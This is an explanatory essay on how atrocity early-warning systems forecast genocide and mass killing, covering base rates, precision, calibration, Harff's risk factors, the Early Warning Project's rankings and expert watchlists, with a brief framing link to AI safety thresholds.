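# How Atrocity Early-Warning Systems Decide When to Escalate, and What This Implies for AI Safety Thresholds

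## What early-warning systems do, and why rare events make warnings unreliable

Atrocity early-warning systems estimate where genocide or mass killing may begin, so that governments and international bodies can act before it does. Universities, governments, the United Nations and the US Holocaust Memorial Museum all run such systems, and their methods differ widely. Some publish a yearly statistical risk ranking of nearly every country. Others rely on analysts who follow one crisis closely, or on people in threatened places who send alerts by text message.

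### The events they try to predict

The 1948 Genocide Convention defines genocide as certain acts committed with intent to destroy a national, ethnic, racial or religious group, in whole or in part. This definition does not cover political groups, so researchers use the term politicide for the mass murder of people because of their political opposition. Statistical studies often count genocide and politicide together. Goldsmith and Butcher, in *Genocide Forecasting*, use political scientist Barbara Harff's definition, which covers sustained policies by a ruling elite or its agents, or by either side in a civil war, that aim to destroy a communal or political group.

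Intent is hard to establish, so some forecasters prefer an event they can count. The Early Warning Project, which the Holocaust Museum runs with Dartmouth College, forecasts mass killing, meaning that armed groups deliberately kill at least 1,000 civilians of a targeted group in one country within a year. The broadest term is "atrocity crimes", which the UN uses for genocide, crimes against humanity and war crimes. Many users also include ethnic cleansing. Woocher (2007) argued in *Early Warning for the Prevention of Genocide and Mass Atrocities* that warnings should cover roughly this range. He drew on Howard Adelman and Astri Suhrke's evaluation of the warnings before the 1994 genocide in Rwanda. They reasoned that if the killing of 300 Tutsi already counted as genocide in law, a warning of genocide might suggest only a few hundred more deaths.

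Cut-offs based on death counts also cause problems, some of which Håvard Hegre, a conflict researcher at Uppsala University, described in an essay for *Taking Stock of Early Warning for Atrocity Prevention* (2022), by Zapata, Abdulshafi and colleagues. Among armed conflicts involving a state in 2020, a cut-off of 1,000 deaths a year barely includes the fighting in Ethiopia's Tigray region and excludes Mali and Burkina Faso, though Hegre doubts the conflicts there were fundamentally different. A cut-off of 25 deaths would include countries as quiet as Algeria. Hegre would rather forecast the number of deaths each month.

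Most atrocity forecasts still address a yes-or-no question, usually whether a new episode of killing will start (an "onset"). This can confuse readers of the rankings. In the Early Warning Project's *Countries at Risk for Intrastate Mass Killing 2024–25* (2024), seven of the top fifteen countries already had a mass killing under way. Their scores estimate the chance that another would begin, with a different perpetrator or group of victims.

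### Risk, warning and escalation

People use "early warning" loosely for everything from a ten-year forecast to an urgent phone call. It helps to keep three things apart.

A risk assessment estimates how likely an onset is over a year or more, mostly from slow-changing conditions such as infant mortality, political institutions or a history of earlier killings. It produces a watch list, which is very useful when few people are available to monitor countries. In 2007, according to Woocher, the UN's Special Adviser on the Prevention of Genocide had two full-time professional staff. But risk assessments are slow to reflect new events. The Early Warning Project published its 2024–25 ranking in December 2024 from data that ended in 2023, so the fall of Bashar al-Assad's government in Syria that month could not affect it. The project describes the ranking as a starting point for further research.

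An early warning is an alert to someone who can act that a particular danger is growing. Analysts need close to real-time monitoring to produce one. Woocher reports that scholars generally agree they are better at identifying countries at high risk over several years than at telling when killing is about to start. Chiara De Franco, who studied seven cases of conflict escalation, argues in Zapata and colleagues' collection that a warning is an attempt to change a particular recipient's mind. She also argues that an alert can come too early to be useful to an official already busy with current crises.

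Escalation means moving to a response that takes more resources or involves more senior officials, which may be anything from closer monitoring to coercion. Someone other than the forecaster usually makes this decision. A risk estimate of 7% does not determine whether a foreign ministry should send an envoy or impose sanctions. Analysts face a smaller version of the same problem when they decide whether to raise the alarm. They risk neglecting a worsening situation by waiting, or being seen as raising false alarms if they give a warning and nothing happens.

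### How rare the events are

Both mistakes are hard to avoid because the events are so uncommon. An event's base rate is how often it occurs among all cases, before anyone considers warning signs. The Early Warning Project's *Countries at Risk for Mass Killing 2022–23* (2022) put the base rate for a new mass killing at about 1% of countries a year, or one or two countries. The 2024–25 edition put it at about 1.4%, or roughly two countries. Genocide and politicide are rarer still. Goldsmith and Butcher put them at about 0.5% of country-years (a country-year is one country observed for one year), compared with 1.8% for the onset of civil war and 6.2% for coups and coup attempts.

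Even for countries near the top of a ranking, the most likely outcome is that no new mass killing begins. Only four of the 168 countries in the 2024–25 assessment had an estimated risk above 10% over two years. The next edition, the Early Warning Project's *Countries at Risk for a New Intrastate Mass Killing*, ranked India fourth. The Wire's *India Among Top Countries at Risk of Mass Atrocities* reported India's estimated risk as 7.5% by the end of 2026.

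### A worked example

In *Making a Case for (Imperfect) Statistical Modeling*, the political scientist Jay Ulfelder (2011) defends statistical models as more accurate than expert judgement, but his example shows how far short even a good model falls when events are rare. The example concerns civil wars, which are more frequent than genocides and so somewhat easier to forecast.

Suppose civil wars begin in five of 150 countries each year. A forecaster who always predicts peace will be correct for 145 countries, or 97% of them, but the forecast is worthless because it misses all five wars.

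Suppose a statistical model gives each country a probability of war, and someone chooses a threshold and flags every country above it. Ulfelder uses the threshold at which the model's error rate is the same for countries that will have a war and countries that will not. He assumes the model is 80% accurate at that threshold, which was about the state of the art in forecasting political instability in 2011. The model then correctly flags four of the five onsets (80%), but it also wrongly flags 29 of the 145 peaceful countries (20%).

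| | Onset follows | No onset follows | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Flagged** | 4 hits | 29 false alarms | 33 |
| **Not flagged** | 1 miss | 116 correctly left off | 117 |
| **Total** | 5 | 145 | 150 |

People often confuse two measures that come from this table. The hit rate is the share of actual onsets that the model flagged, here four out of five, or 80%. Precision is the share of flagged countries that went on to have an onset, here four out of 33, or 12%. The model would look good to a historian looking back at the five wars, but not to an official who can fund only a handful of preventive missions, because 29 of the 33 flagged countries will stay at peace and nobody knows which.

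The model is equally accurate with both groups of countries. The trouble is that one group is 29 times as large as the other, so a modest error rate among the peaceful countries produces far more names than a high success rate among the others. In general, if *b* is the base rate, *h* the hit rate and *f* the share of non-onsets that the model wrongly flags, then

precision = *hb* / (*hb* + *f*(1 − *b*)).

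Ulfelder's numbers (*b* = 1/30, *h* = 0.8, *f* = 0.2) give the 12% precision above. If *h* and *f* stay the same, precision falls to about 5% at the 1.4% base rate for mass killing. At the 0.5% rate for genocide and politicide, it is about 2%, or one real onset for every fifty countries flagged.

Ulfelder then imagines a breakthrough that raises accuracy to 95%, which he did not expect to see in his lifetime. With figures rounded to whole countries, the model would catch all five onsets and wrongly flag seven of the 145 other countries. The list would shrink from 33 countries to 12, but false alarms would still outnumber hits, and precision would be 42%.

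The list can still be useful. In the 80% version, a flagged country is about fourteen times as likely to have a war as an unflagged one (four in 33 against one in 117). That difference helps a lot in deciding which countries to read about more closely, but it is rather little to go on when deciding where to send troops.

One way to improve precision is to look only where the event is less rare. Harff's model covered countries already in an internal war or a regime collapse between 1955 and 1997, and sorted those that went on to genocide or politicide from those that did not. By Woocher's count of her results, 35 of 126 such crises led to genocide or politicide. The model flagged 51 crises, including 26 of those 35, and missed the other nine. Its hit rate of 74% is below that of Ulfelder's imaginary model, yet its precision is 51%, because the base rate among countries in crisis is 28%. These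 counts describe how well the model fitted past cases, and it would probably do worse on new ones. But of 39 genocides and politicides between 1955 and 2002, 18 began less than a year after the wider crisis did, so a yearly list limited to countries already in crisis would leave out many of the places where killing was about to start.

### Good rankings, poor warnings

Forecasters often summarise a model's quality in one number, the AUC (area under the curve). The AUC is the chance that the model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen case that had an onset than to a randomly chosen case that did not. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. The measure is popular because it does not depend on the choice of threshold.

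The AUC also does not depend on the base rate, which is a weakness here. It compares one onset with one non-onset at a time, however rare onsets are. If the world held ten copies of every peaceful country, the AUC would stay the same but there would be ten times as many false alarms. Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015), in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, illustrate this with two sets of twenty cases. In both sets, a classifier catches 60% of the positive cases and correctly clears 60% of the negative ones, so its accuracy is also 60%. Precision is 0.6 in the set with ten of each, but only 0.33 in the set with five positives and fifteen negatives.

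The same thing has happened with real forecasts of genocide. The Atrocity Forecasting Project, an academic group to which Goldsmith and Butcher belong, published a list of the fifteen countries most at risk for 2011–15. Goldsmith and Butcher later checked it against the onsets of genocide and politicide recorded by the Political Instability Task Force, a US-sponsored research group. There were two onsets, one in the Central African Republic, which was at the top of the list, and one in Iraq, which was not on it. The AUC was 0.96, close to perfect, but only one of the fifteen listed countries was a hit. When they used a looser standard, the judgements of the campaign group Genocide Watch, the AUC fell to 0.81 but the number of hits rose to four, since there were now nine events instead of two. Precision was therefore worse under the standard that gave the better AUC. The AUC of 0.96 is also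 fragile because it is based on only two events.

A model can rank countries well and still get their probabilities wrong. A model is well calibrated if its stated probabilities match actual frequencies, so that events it gives a 10% chance happen about one time in ten. If we halved every probability from a well-calibrated model, the order of the countries and the AUC would stay the same, but every estimate would be half what it should be. Medical researchers regularly see this problem. In *Prediction models developed using artificial intelligence*, a 2026 study of deep-vein blood clots, five models had AUCs between 0.81 and 0.84, but one overestimated patients' risk over part of the range and another underestimated it. Researchers check calibration far less often than ranking, according to *Calibration*, a paper on medical prediction.

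A ministry that always studies the ten highest-risk countries needs only the ranking to be right, but one that has promised to act whenever risk passes 5% needs accurate probabilities, which are harder to get. The Early Warning Project's estimates for 2024–25 averaged 1.6% over two years, while the historical rate of 1.4% a year would imply about 2.8%. Risk may be lower now than in the past, or the estimates may be too low, and we can't tell which from the ranking.

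### Moving the threshold

An official who finds 33 countries too many can ask for a higher threshold, which shortens the list. But the model cannot separate the 29 false alarms from the four hits, so raising the threshold will eventually drop countries where war is coming along with the false alarms. A threshold low enough to flag all 150 countries would miss no wars but raise 145 false alarms, and one high enough to flag none would miss all five wars. Any setting in between reduces one kind of error by increasing the other. Reducing both takes a better model, as Ulfelder's step from 80% to 95% accuracy shows, and that requires better data, better methods or a better understanding of why wars begin.

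Statistics can describe this trade-off, but where to set the threshold depends on the harm done by a false alarm, the harm done by a miss, and the response that would follow a warning. Evidence that justifies putting a country on a watch list may be much too thin for sanctions, let alone armed intervention. The decision might belong to the analyst who sees the signs, the minister who will have to answer for the response, or whoever wrote a rule years before the crisis. Practitioners have tried four main ways of deciding when to escalate: a statistical ranking, expert judgement, a checklist of indicators to be weighed, and a trigger fixed in advance by law or by promise. AI developers now face the same kind of decision, because they have promised to add safeguards, delay a release or stop when their systems reach certain levels of dangerous ability.

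## Ranking countries by statistical risk and acting on the top of the list

Supporters of statistical rankings compare them with the methods organisations would otherwise use. Ulfelder, then one of the Early Warning Project's leaders, told the political science blog The Monkey Cage that organisations often relied on individual experts or on lists that staff produced in meetings (*A new project wants to forecast mass killings before they happen*, 2015). He thought that a forecast only had to be better than those methods, not perfect, and that statistical models already were better.

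Statistical models are attractive partly because they apply one rule to every country, so a country can't drop off the list because the analyst who covered it has left. The Early Warning Project also publishes its data and code, so outsiders can check a result or change an input they think is wrong. The project assesses every independent state with more than 500,000 people, 168 in all, and a staff meeting probably couldn't give each of them equal care. In *The Policy Value of Quantitative Atrocity Forecasting Models*, Nanlohy, Butcher and Goldsmith (2017) recommend such models to policymakers as a way to identify the places most at risk.

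Supporters also hope that a ranking will identify places that few people are watching. Ashleigh Landau, in *How to Use The Early Warning Project's Statistical Risk Assessment*, gives the example of Indonesia, which ranked 14th in 2023–24. That might surprise people who think of it mainly as a large democracy. Country experts consulted by the project pointed to growing violence between the government and supporters of independence for the Papua region. The project had already published a study of Papua in 2022, so some specialists knew of the danger, but the ranking drew attention to Indonesia among people who didn't. The model produces one number for the whole country and doesn't refer to Papua, so people have to work out who might attack whom.

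### Multiplying the odds

The best-known model of this kind is Harff's. The CIA commissioned the study behind it in 1998, after President Clinton called for early warning of genocide, and campaign groups later based watch lists partly on its results. Harff (2003), in *No Lessons Learned from the Holocaust?*, compared the 35 internal wars and regime collapses that led to genocide or politicide with the 91 that did not. She left out countries at peace because comparing Rwanda with France, for example, would mostly show that Rwanda was unstable. She wanted to know why war led to genocide in Rwanda and not in Liberia or Nigeria.

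Harff examined conditions one year before each genocide or politicide began and looked for what set those countries apart. Several popular explanations failed. Ethnic diversity made no difference. Infant mortality, a common stand-in for poverty, helps predict which countries fall into crisis, but it did not help predict which countries already in crisis would go on to genocide or politicide. Six factors remained in the final model.

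| Factor | Condition with higher risk | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Political upheaval | More war and regime crisis over the previous 15 years | 1.70 |
| Prior genocide | A genocide or politicide since 1955 | 3.39 |
| Ideology of the rulers | Exclusionary: it justifies persecuting or eliminating some category of people | 2.55 |
| Type of regime | Autocracy | 3.40 |
| Ethnicity of the rulers | They represent an ethnic minority | 2.56 |
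| Trade openness | Low imports and exports relative to the economy | 2.58 |

(Harff's main table prints 3.50 for autocracy, but the coefficient beside it works out at 3.40, which is also the value in her second table. For upheaval and trade, the odds ratio compares a country at the 75th percentile with one at the 25th.)

An odds ratio is the number by which a factor multiplies the odds of an event. The odds are the probability that the event happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, so a 20% chance means odds of 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. Harff used logistic regression, a standard method for estimating the probability of a yes-or-no outcome. If *p* is the probability of genocide or politicide, the model has the form

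log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *a* + *b*₁*x*₁ + *b*₂*x*₂ + … + *b*₆*x*₆.

Each *x* records one factor, usually as 1 if it is present and 0 if it is absent. Each *b* is a coefficient estimated from past cases, and the odds ratio is *e* raised to the power *b*. Because the coefficients add on the logarithmic scale, the odds ratios multiply.

In Harff's model, a country in crisis with none of the six factors has a 2.8% chance of genocide or politicide, or odds of about 0.029. Being an autocracy multiplies the odds by 3.40, to 0.098, which is a probability of 9%. Having had a previous genocide multiplies them by another 3.39, to 0.33, which is a probability of 25%. Together the two factors multiply the odds by about 11.5 but the probability by only about 9, because odds grow faster than probabilities as an event becomes more likely. All six factors together multiply the odds by about 330, to 9.5, which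 is a probability of 90%.

This multiplication assumes that autocracy has the same effect on the odds whatever else is true of the country, and with 35 positive cases Harff had few examples of any particular combination to test that against. Her estimates are therefore uncertain. For a country with every factor except an exclusionary ideology, the model gives 79%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 43% to 95%. The political scientist Chad Hazlett later corrected her analysis.

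Harff sorted past cases into two groups using a probability threshold of 25%, at which the model correctly classified about the same share of genocides as of non-genocides. An autocracy with a previous genocide falls almost exactly on that threshold. The model missed nine genocides and politicides. It missed two of them, in Chile in 1973 and the Philippines in 1972, because it used data from a year earlier, when both countries were still democracies. Augusto Pinochet and Ferdinand Marcos then ended democratic rule, and their governments carried out the killings.

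To assess future risk, Harff dropped the 25% threshold and ranked 25 countries with armed conflicts in about 2001 by how many of the six factors each had. Iraq had all six, as Afghanistan had under the Taliban, while Myanmar, Burundi and Rwanda had five. A count is easy to explain to an official, but it ignores the factors' different weights. By Harff's odds ratios, autocracy and a prior genocide (11.5 combined) slightly outweigh high upheaval, an exclusionary ideology and a minority elite (11.1 combined), yet a country with the second set would rank higher. Harff did not want anyone to use the count alone. She thought the danger in Myanmar was lower than its five factors implied, partly because the military government was seeking settlements with most of the separatist groups it had been fighting.

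### From countries in crisis to every country

Harff's model applies only once a crisis has begun. The Atrocity Forecasting Project built a two-stage model to cover countries at peace as well. The first stage estimates how likely a country is to become politically unstable, and the second uses that instability to estimate the chance of genocide or politicide. The project's papers, listed by the Australian National University, include separate studies of elections, ethnicity and economic conditions as risk factors. Elections are particularly useful for forecasting because they come and go within a year, while a country's history of genocide does not change.

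Each of the project's forecasts covers five years. The longer period makes the event less rare, since an annual rate of 0.5% becomes about 2.5% over five years, or roughly four countries out of 160. But it also removes almost all information about timing, because a forecast for 2011–15 is equally correct whether the killing starts in the first month or the last.

Goldsmith (2016) listed the fifteen countries for 2011–15 in this order: the Central African Republic, the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Chad, Somalia, Angola, Myanmar, Sri Lanka, Ecuador, Burundi, Afghanistan, Syria, Guinea, Cameroon, Uganda and Libya. Goldsmith and Butcher (2017) presented new forecasts for 2016–20. According to the University of Sydney's *Fifteen nations placed on genocide watchlist* (2016), only five countries stayed on the list: the Central African Republic, Somalia, Afghanistan, Syria and Libya. Myanmar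 was among the ten that dropped out, and the Early Warning Project dates the start of the state's mass killing of Rohingya civilians to 2016.

The Early Warning Project also ranks countries at peace, but it forecasts mass killing rather than genocide. The project's *Why We Assess Risks of Mass Killing Rather Than Genocide* explains that this is partly because there have been few genocides, and a model has trouble finding useful patterns in so few events. In 2015 the project averaged three models and covered only killings by states. It now uses a single model that also covers killings by rebels and other armed groups.

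The Early Warning Project's statistical model uses about 30 variables, including population, infant mortality, coup attempts in the past five years, deaths in battle, earlier mass killings, bans on political parties, and whether top leaders approve of political killings. The project accepts only data that are public, regularly updated, available for nearly every country, and traceable back to at least 1960. This rules out dangerous speech, for example, which might well help to predict killing, because nobody has decades of worldwide data on it.

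The model is a logistic regression, like Harff's, with an added safeguard called elastic-net regularisation. The safeguard is necessary because at one or two new mass killings a year, the record since 1960 contains only about a hundred of them. Ordinary regression with 30 variables would fit some accidents of that record as though they were real patterns, which statisticians call overfitting. The elastic net makes large coefficients costly. The computer looks for the coefficients that minimise

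(misfit to past cases) + *λ* [*α* Σ|*b*| + (1 − *α*) Σ*b*²/2],

where *λ* sets the size of the penalty and *α*, between 0 and 1, sets the balance between its two parts. The part with absolute values pushes weak coefficients all the way to zero, which removes those variables from the model. The part with squares discourages any single coefficient from becoming very large, so closely related variables, such as censorship and freedom of discussion, tend to share the weight between them. A variable keeps a large coefficient only if it improves the fit enough to pay for the penalty.

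The project then feeds the latest data into the fitted model to estimate each country's chance of a new mass killing over two calendar years. The Early Warning Project's *Summary Handout* (2025) for the latest edition, released on 15 December 2025, lists the ten highest-risk countries in order as Myanmar, Chad, Sudan, India, Burkina Faso, Pakistan, Afghanistan, Nigeria, Yemen and Guinea. India's estimated risk is 7.5%, as The Wire reported, so the three countries above it have estimated risks at least that high.

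Because the data arrive late, nearly half of the two-year period had passed before these estimates came out. The project tries to make up for this with an online tool that lets users enter recent events. In the 2024–25 edition, Bangladesh ranked 13th, with a risk of 4.9%. If a user changed only one input, to indicate that political killings were systematic and approved by top leaders, Bangladesh rose to sixth, at 8%.

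### Thirty names a year

A country counts as high-risk because of its rank, regardless of its probability of atrocities. The Early Warning Project's *About the Statistical Risk Assessment* applies the label to the top 30, and the Atrocity Forecasting Project names 15. Because the cut-offs are fixed in advance, each list is as long in a calm year as in a dangerous one.

The probability behind a given rank can change a lot from year to year. In its 2022–23 edition, the Early Warning Project ranked Pakistan first, with about a one in six chance of a new mass killing. A year later, according to Landau, Afghanistan ranked first with only 6.5%. In 2025–26, India ranked fourth with 7.5%, which would have put it first two years earlier. A government that had promised to act on the top three countries would therefore have acted on Afghanistan at 6.5% but not on India at 7.5%. If it had instead promised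 to act on any country above 10%, it would have had to act on three countries in 2022–23 and none the following year.

Ranks can also move when little has changed in the country. South Sudan rose from 86th to 18th between the 2023–24 and 2024–25 editions, although its data had barely changed. The Early Warning Project attributed the jump to minor adjustments to the model, which can have large effects when a model uses many variables to predict a rare event. By 2025–26 South Sudan was out of the top 30 again. Burkina Faso rose from 29th to sixth in 2024–25, partly because the project had only just recorded a mass killing that began there in 2019.

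The top of the list is steadier. When the project refitted its model on many slightly altered versions of the historical data, a method called bootstrapping, the 19 highest-ranked countries of 2021–22 consistently stayed within the top 30. This is reassuring about those 19, but it gives no reason to treat the 30th country very differently from the 31st.

A cut-off by rank is a sensible way to allocate analysts' time, because someone who can study only a fixed number of countries needs a list of that length. In the project's own tests, about two in three countries that went on to have a new mass killing had been in the top 30. But most organisations cannot study 30 countries in depth. As examples of in-depth study, the project lists six of its own reports on single countries, published between 2016 and 2024.

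The project recommends a correspondingly modest response. It asks policymakers to consider whether they are paying enough attention to the risk of atrocities in each of the top 30 countries, and suggests further study of who might attack whom, which events could set off violence, and what might restrain it. The US government has a standard procedure for such studies, the Atrocity Risk Assessment Framework. US law also lists the ranking as one source for choosing priority countries under the Global Fragility Act. Goldsmith made similar suggestions for the 2016–20 list. According to the University of Sydney, he wanted satellite monitoring and more attention from intelligence and political risk analysts.

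A high rank doesn't even guarantee that the museum publishing the ranking will study the country. Its staff also consider whether they or their partners can do fieldwork there, whether they could work usefully with the people in danger, and whether the case already gets the attention it deserves. Any diplomatic pressure, sanctions or troop deployments would come later and be based on other evidence.

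### Predictors and causes

Officials who decide to act will learn little from the model about what to change. Population improves the forecast because large countries have had more mass killings, but a large population does not directly cause them. The Early Warning Project also finds higher risk in countries that have not joined the treaty protocol under which individuals can complain to a UN committee about violations of their civil and political rights. Persuading a government to join would lower the country's score without necessarily making anyone safer. A falling score is therefore poor evidence that a policy has worked.

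Low scores need the same caution. Venezuela ranked only 81st in 2024–25, although nearly eight million people had left since 2014 and UN investigators had found reasonable grounds to believe that the government had committed crimes against humanity. Its estimate was low mainly because it is in the Americas. The project notes that Venezuela's abuses had not so far included large-scale killing, and it recommends a closer look wherever the model and the experts disagree.

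Harff interpreted her own regression much more boldly. She called the six factors causal and drew advice from them, including that closer economic ties with the rest of the world would make rulers less likely to target minorities and opponents. She had better grounds for this than a bare correlation, since she chose the factors from theories about why rulers kill and measured them before the killing began. But measuring them first does not rule out a common cause. A long war could both reduce trade and push a government towards mass killing, in which case opening up trade would do little to prevent the killing. Harff accepted a similar doubt about her finding that countries ruled by ethnic minorities seemed to have fewer political ties abroad, because she could not tell which caused the other. The Early Warning Project's refusal to draw policy advice from its model is safer, but it leaves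 officials to find out elsewhere what would help.

### Killings by foreign armies

The Early Warning Project forecasts killings only when the perpetrators and victims live in the same country, or when a foreign force coordinates the killing closely with the victims' own government. According to the 2024–25 edition, this definition excludes Russian forces' deliberate targeting of civilians in Ukraine, the Saudi-led coalition's killing of civilians in Yemen, and civilian deaths in the war between Israel and Hamas.

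These are some of the best-known killings of civilians in recent years, and the distinction makes no difference to the people in danger. Anyone who uses the project's world map to judge the danger to civilians will be badly misled about a country facing invasion. The gap is especially awkward for a Holocaust museum, since Nazi Germany killed most of its victims outside its own borders.

The Early Warning Project's *What Constitutes a Mass Killing?* addresses the comparison with the Holocaust and says that the exclusion of killing between states is practical and implies no moral judgement. Invasions and wars between states have been extremely rare since 1945, so a model has few cases to learn from. The project also has limited staff, and killing within states has been by far the most common kind of mass killing in that period.

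The shortage of cases is a good reason to leave foreign armies out of the statistical model. The project also told its panel of experts to ignore them, and there the shortage of cases is a weaker reason, because experts could have judged the danger from a threatened invasion without decades of data. Only the shortage of staff explains that instruction. The project said it might reconsider if better data became available or wars between states became more common. Russia has since launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, but the 2025–26 edition still excluded foreign armies.

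## Letting experts judge and place countries on watchlists

Analysts who follow a threatened country closely may know what its president intends, what orders the army has received, which preachers are calling for violence and where troops are moving. Few worldwide datasets record any of this, and analysts can raise the alarm the day they learn of it instead of waiting for next year's data.

### What yearly data leave out

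Data on Myanmar's 2021 coup took most of two years to reach the Early Warning Project's risk rankings. The army overthrew the elected government in February 2021, and the project dates a new mass killing, of civilians suspected of opposing the junta, to the same year. Yet the project's *Statistical Risk Assessment 2021–22* (2021), published nine months after the coup, ranked Myanmar 17th. Myanmar rose to third only in the November 2022 edition, with an estimated risk of 11%. The project calculated that without the coup and an increase in political killings, the estimate would have been 5% and Myanmar would have stayed 17th. It acknowledged that the new ranking came much too late for early warning.

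The model ranked Myanmar 17th, well inside the top 30, but unlike analysts, it could not react to the coup. *Atrocity Alert* is a weekly bulletin from the Global Centre for the Responsibility to Protect, a research and campaign group in New York. In a list of thirteen issues from around mid-2021, six have Myanmar in the title. The coup was already in the newspapers by then, so this is evidence that experts react quickly, not that they foresaw the killing.

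Ethiopia is better evidence of foresight. The International Crisis Group, which researches conflicts and campaigns to prevent them, described its 2020 warnings in an anniversary brochure, *CrisisWatch* (2023). In June, its analysts reported rising tension after leaders of the Tigray region planned an election that the federal government had postponed. By October, Tigray's ruling party had recalled its representatives from the capital and the federal government was cutting ties with the region's leaders. Crisis Group then issued a formal alert that the dispute could turn violent within weeks. War broke out in November, and estimates suggest that hundreds of thousands of civilians died. *The Evolution of Mass Atrocity Early Warning in the UN Secretariat* (McLoughlin, Gifkins and Bellamy, 2023) reports that UN analysts also saw the danger growing. The Early Warning Project's model had placed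 Ethiopia in its top ten too, but a ranking updated once a year could not show the dispute escalating in October.

Sometimes a country's risk ranking falls when other evidence suggests the danger is rising. In December 2021, Hindu religious leaders in India called for mass killings of Muslims. In the next risk ranking, India fell from second to eighth, mainly because its score for men's freedom of movement had improved. If that score had stayed the same, India would have ranked first. The model has no variable for dangerous speech, but an analyst would have taken the speeches into account. It is harder to say whether the analyst would have been right to do so, because hateful speech is also common in countries where no mass killing follows.

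The score for freedom of movement comes from Varieties of Democracy, a research project that asks specialists to rate countries. So the statistical model also relies on expert judgement, but it uses ratings collected once a year and weights them by a fixed rule. Experts who place countries on a watchlist decide for themselves what matters and can change their minds at any time.

### Genocide Watch

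Genocide Watch, a campaign group, judges countries against a model by the scholar and activist Gregory Stanton. In his account genocide develops in ten stages, from classifying people as "us" and "them" to denying the crime afterwards. The group issues alerts at three levels, called Watch, Warning and Emergency. The US Holocaust Memorial Museum once used the same three names, with different meanings.

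| Level | Genocide Watch, 2026 | Genocide Watch, 2018 | Holocaust Museum, 2008 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Watch** | Signs of the early stages | Signs of possible persecution | Serious potential for mass violence |
| **Warning** | Preparation by perpetrators and persecution of a group | Massacres occurring and genocide imminent | Organised violence that threatens to become genocide or related crimes |
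| **Emergency** | Genocidal massacres and other acts of genocide | Genocide under way | Genocide or related crimes occurring or immediately threatened |

The 2026 wording is Genocide Watch's own, as quoted in the Wikipedia article *Genocide Watch*. The 2018 wording comes from Gibson (2018), writing for the Borgen Project, an anti-poverty campaign. The 2008 wording comes from the US Holocaust Memorial Museum's Committee on Conscience.

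The differences matter to anyone who wants to tie a response to a level. If Gibson described the levels accurately, a massacre that prompted a Warning in 2018 would now prompt an Emergency. The stages are also only a rough guide to timing. The Montreal Holocaust Museum's *The ten stages of genocide* explains that they can occur out of order and that several can be present at once, so a country may reach "preparation" without having passed through every earlier stage.

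Genocide Watch wants its readers to act as well as stay informed. It coordinates the Alliance Against Genocide, a coalition that it says tries to create the political will to prevent and stop genocide and to bring perpetrators to justice.

### The Global Centre's two tiers

The Global Centre for the Responsibility to Protect is named after the principle, which UN members accepted in 2005, that governments have a responsibility to protect people from atrocity crimes. It places countries in one of two tiers. *Populations at Risk, July 2026* (2026) defines a Current Crisis as a situation where mass atrocity crimes are occurring and urgent action is needed. Imminent Risk means that the risk of such crimes occurring or recurring is significant unless someone takes effective preventive action. Neither definition includes a death toll or a probability, so a country moves between tiers when the Centre's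 view of it changes.

The Centre updates its analysis in March, July and November. Each entry lists five factors worsening the situation and recommends action to prevent or halt the crimes. The Centre also lobbies governments directly, as in its *Letter to UN Human Rights Council members on atrocity prevention priorities* (2026).

In mid-2026 the Global Centre for the Responsibility to Protect's *Populations At Risk* page listed 19 situations under Current Crisis and only four under Imminent Risk: Cameroon, the Central African Republic, Eritrea and Yemen. Most entries are therefore calls to respond to atrocities that have already begun.

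This partly explains why the Centre's list differs from the statistical ranking, which forecasts new mass killings. Six of the top ten countries in the Early Warning Project's 2025–26 ranking were in one of the Centre's tiers. Pakistan and Guinea were in its archive. India appeared only among the countries the weekly bulletin had covered, and Chad only in an archived entry on the Lake Chad basin. In such cases the experts may know something that isn't in the data, or the model may have flagged a country the experts have stopped watching.

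### CrisisWatch

The International Crisis Group has published CrisisWatch every month since September 2003. It covers conflict in general, so a coup or a border clash counts even if nobody is targeting civilians. According to Crisis Group's *CrisisWatch* page, researchers in Brussels write the entries using information from field staff, who then review them. The bulletin covers more than 70 situations, and the team monitors over 50 others in case they move towards violence.

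An arrow on each entry shows whether the situation deteriorated, improved or stayed the same over the past month. The team may add an alert for the coming month, for either a risk of conflict or an opportunity to make peace. Analysts compare each country only with itself a month earlier, so the arrows show change, not how bad things are. *Crisis Crunching* (Crisis Group, 2020) gives the example of June 2019, when Syria was in all-out war but counted as unchanged, while Tunisia, which was fairly peaceful, had deteriorated.

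Crisis Group writes CrisisWatch for decision-makers and wants them to step in early. It does not assign a particular response to an arrow or an alert, and it makes most of its policy recommendations in longer reports.

### Asking experts for numbers

The accuracy of a watchlist level is hard to score. If the Centre rates a country at Imminent Risk and no atrocities occur for a year, the Centre may have been wrong, or the risk may have been real and the country was lucky. The Early Warning Project tried two ways of getting judgements that people could check.

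One was a yearly survey that showed experts two countries at a time and asked which was more likely to have a new mass killing. This is an easier question than "How likely is a mass killing in Chad?", and it spares each expert from ranking the whole world. With 160 countries there are 12,720 possible pairs, so nobody answers them all, and a computer has to combine many people's partial answers. One standard way to do this, the Bradley–Terry model, gives each country *i* a score *s*ᵢ such that

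probability that an expert picks *i* over *j* = *s*ᵢ / (*s*ᵢ + *s*ⱼ).

If Chad's score is three times Togo's, experts choosing between the two would be expected to pick Chad three times out of four. A computer finds the scores that best fit all the answers and ranks the countries by them. The ranking shows which countries experts worry about most, but not how likely a mass killing is in any of them.

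The project's other method, an online opinion pool, produced probabilities. According to Nesta, a British innovation foundation, the survey helped the project choose 17 higher-risk countries for forecasters to follow over a year. Ulfelder told The Monkey Cage that a typical question was whether a new mass killing would begin in Yemen before 2016. Participants chose which questions to answer, saw the group's overall forecast, discussed it and revised their own forecasts whenever they liked. The project published the pool's forecasts alongside the model's without averaging the two.

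The pool's forecasts could differ widely even among countries that the model put in the same high-risk group. The US Holocaust Memorial Museum's undated article *Chad* reports that the pool gave Chad an 8% chance of a new mass killing by the state, against 22% for Iraq, 23% for Pakistan and 38% for Myanmar. Chad had a history of coups and ethnic conflict and unstable neighbors, which all suggested high risk. But two analysts who knew the country pointed out that President Idriss Déby had put relatives in key posts and made an ally of Sudan. They thought any coup would probably come from his own circle, so he had less reason to attack another ethnic group. A regression on yearly data could hardly have taken this into account.

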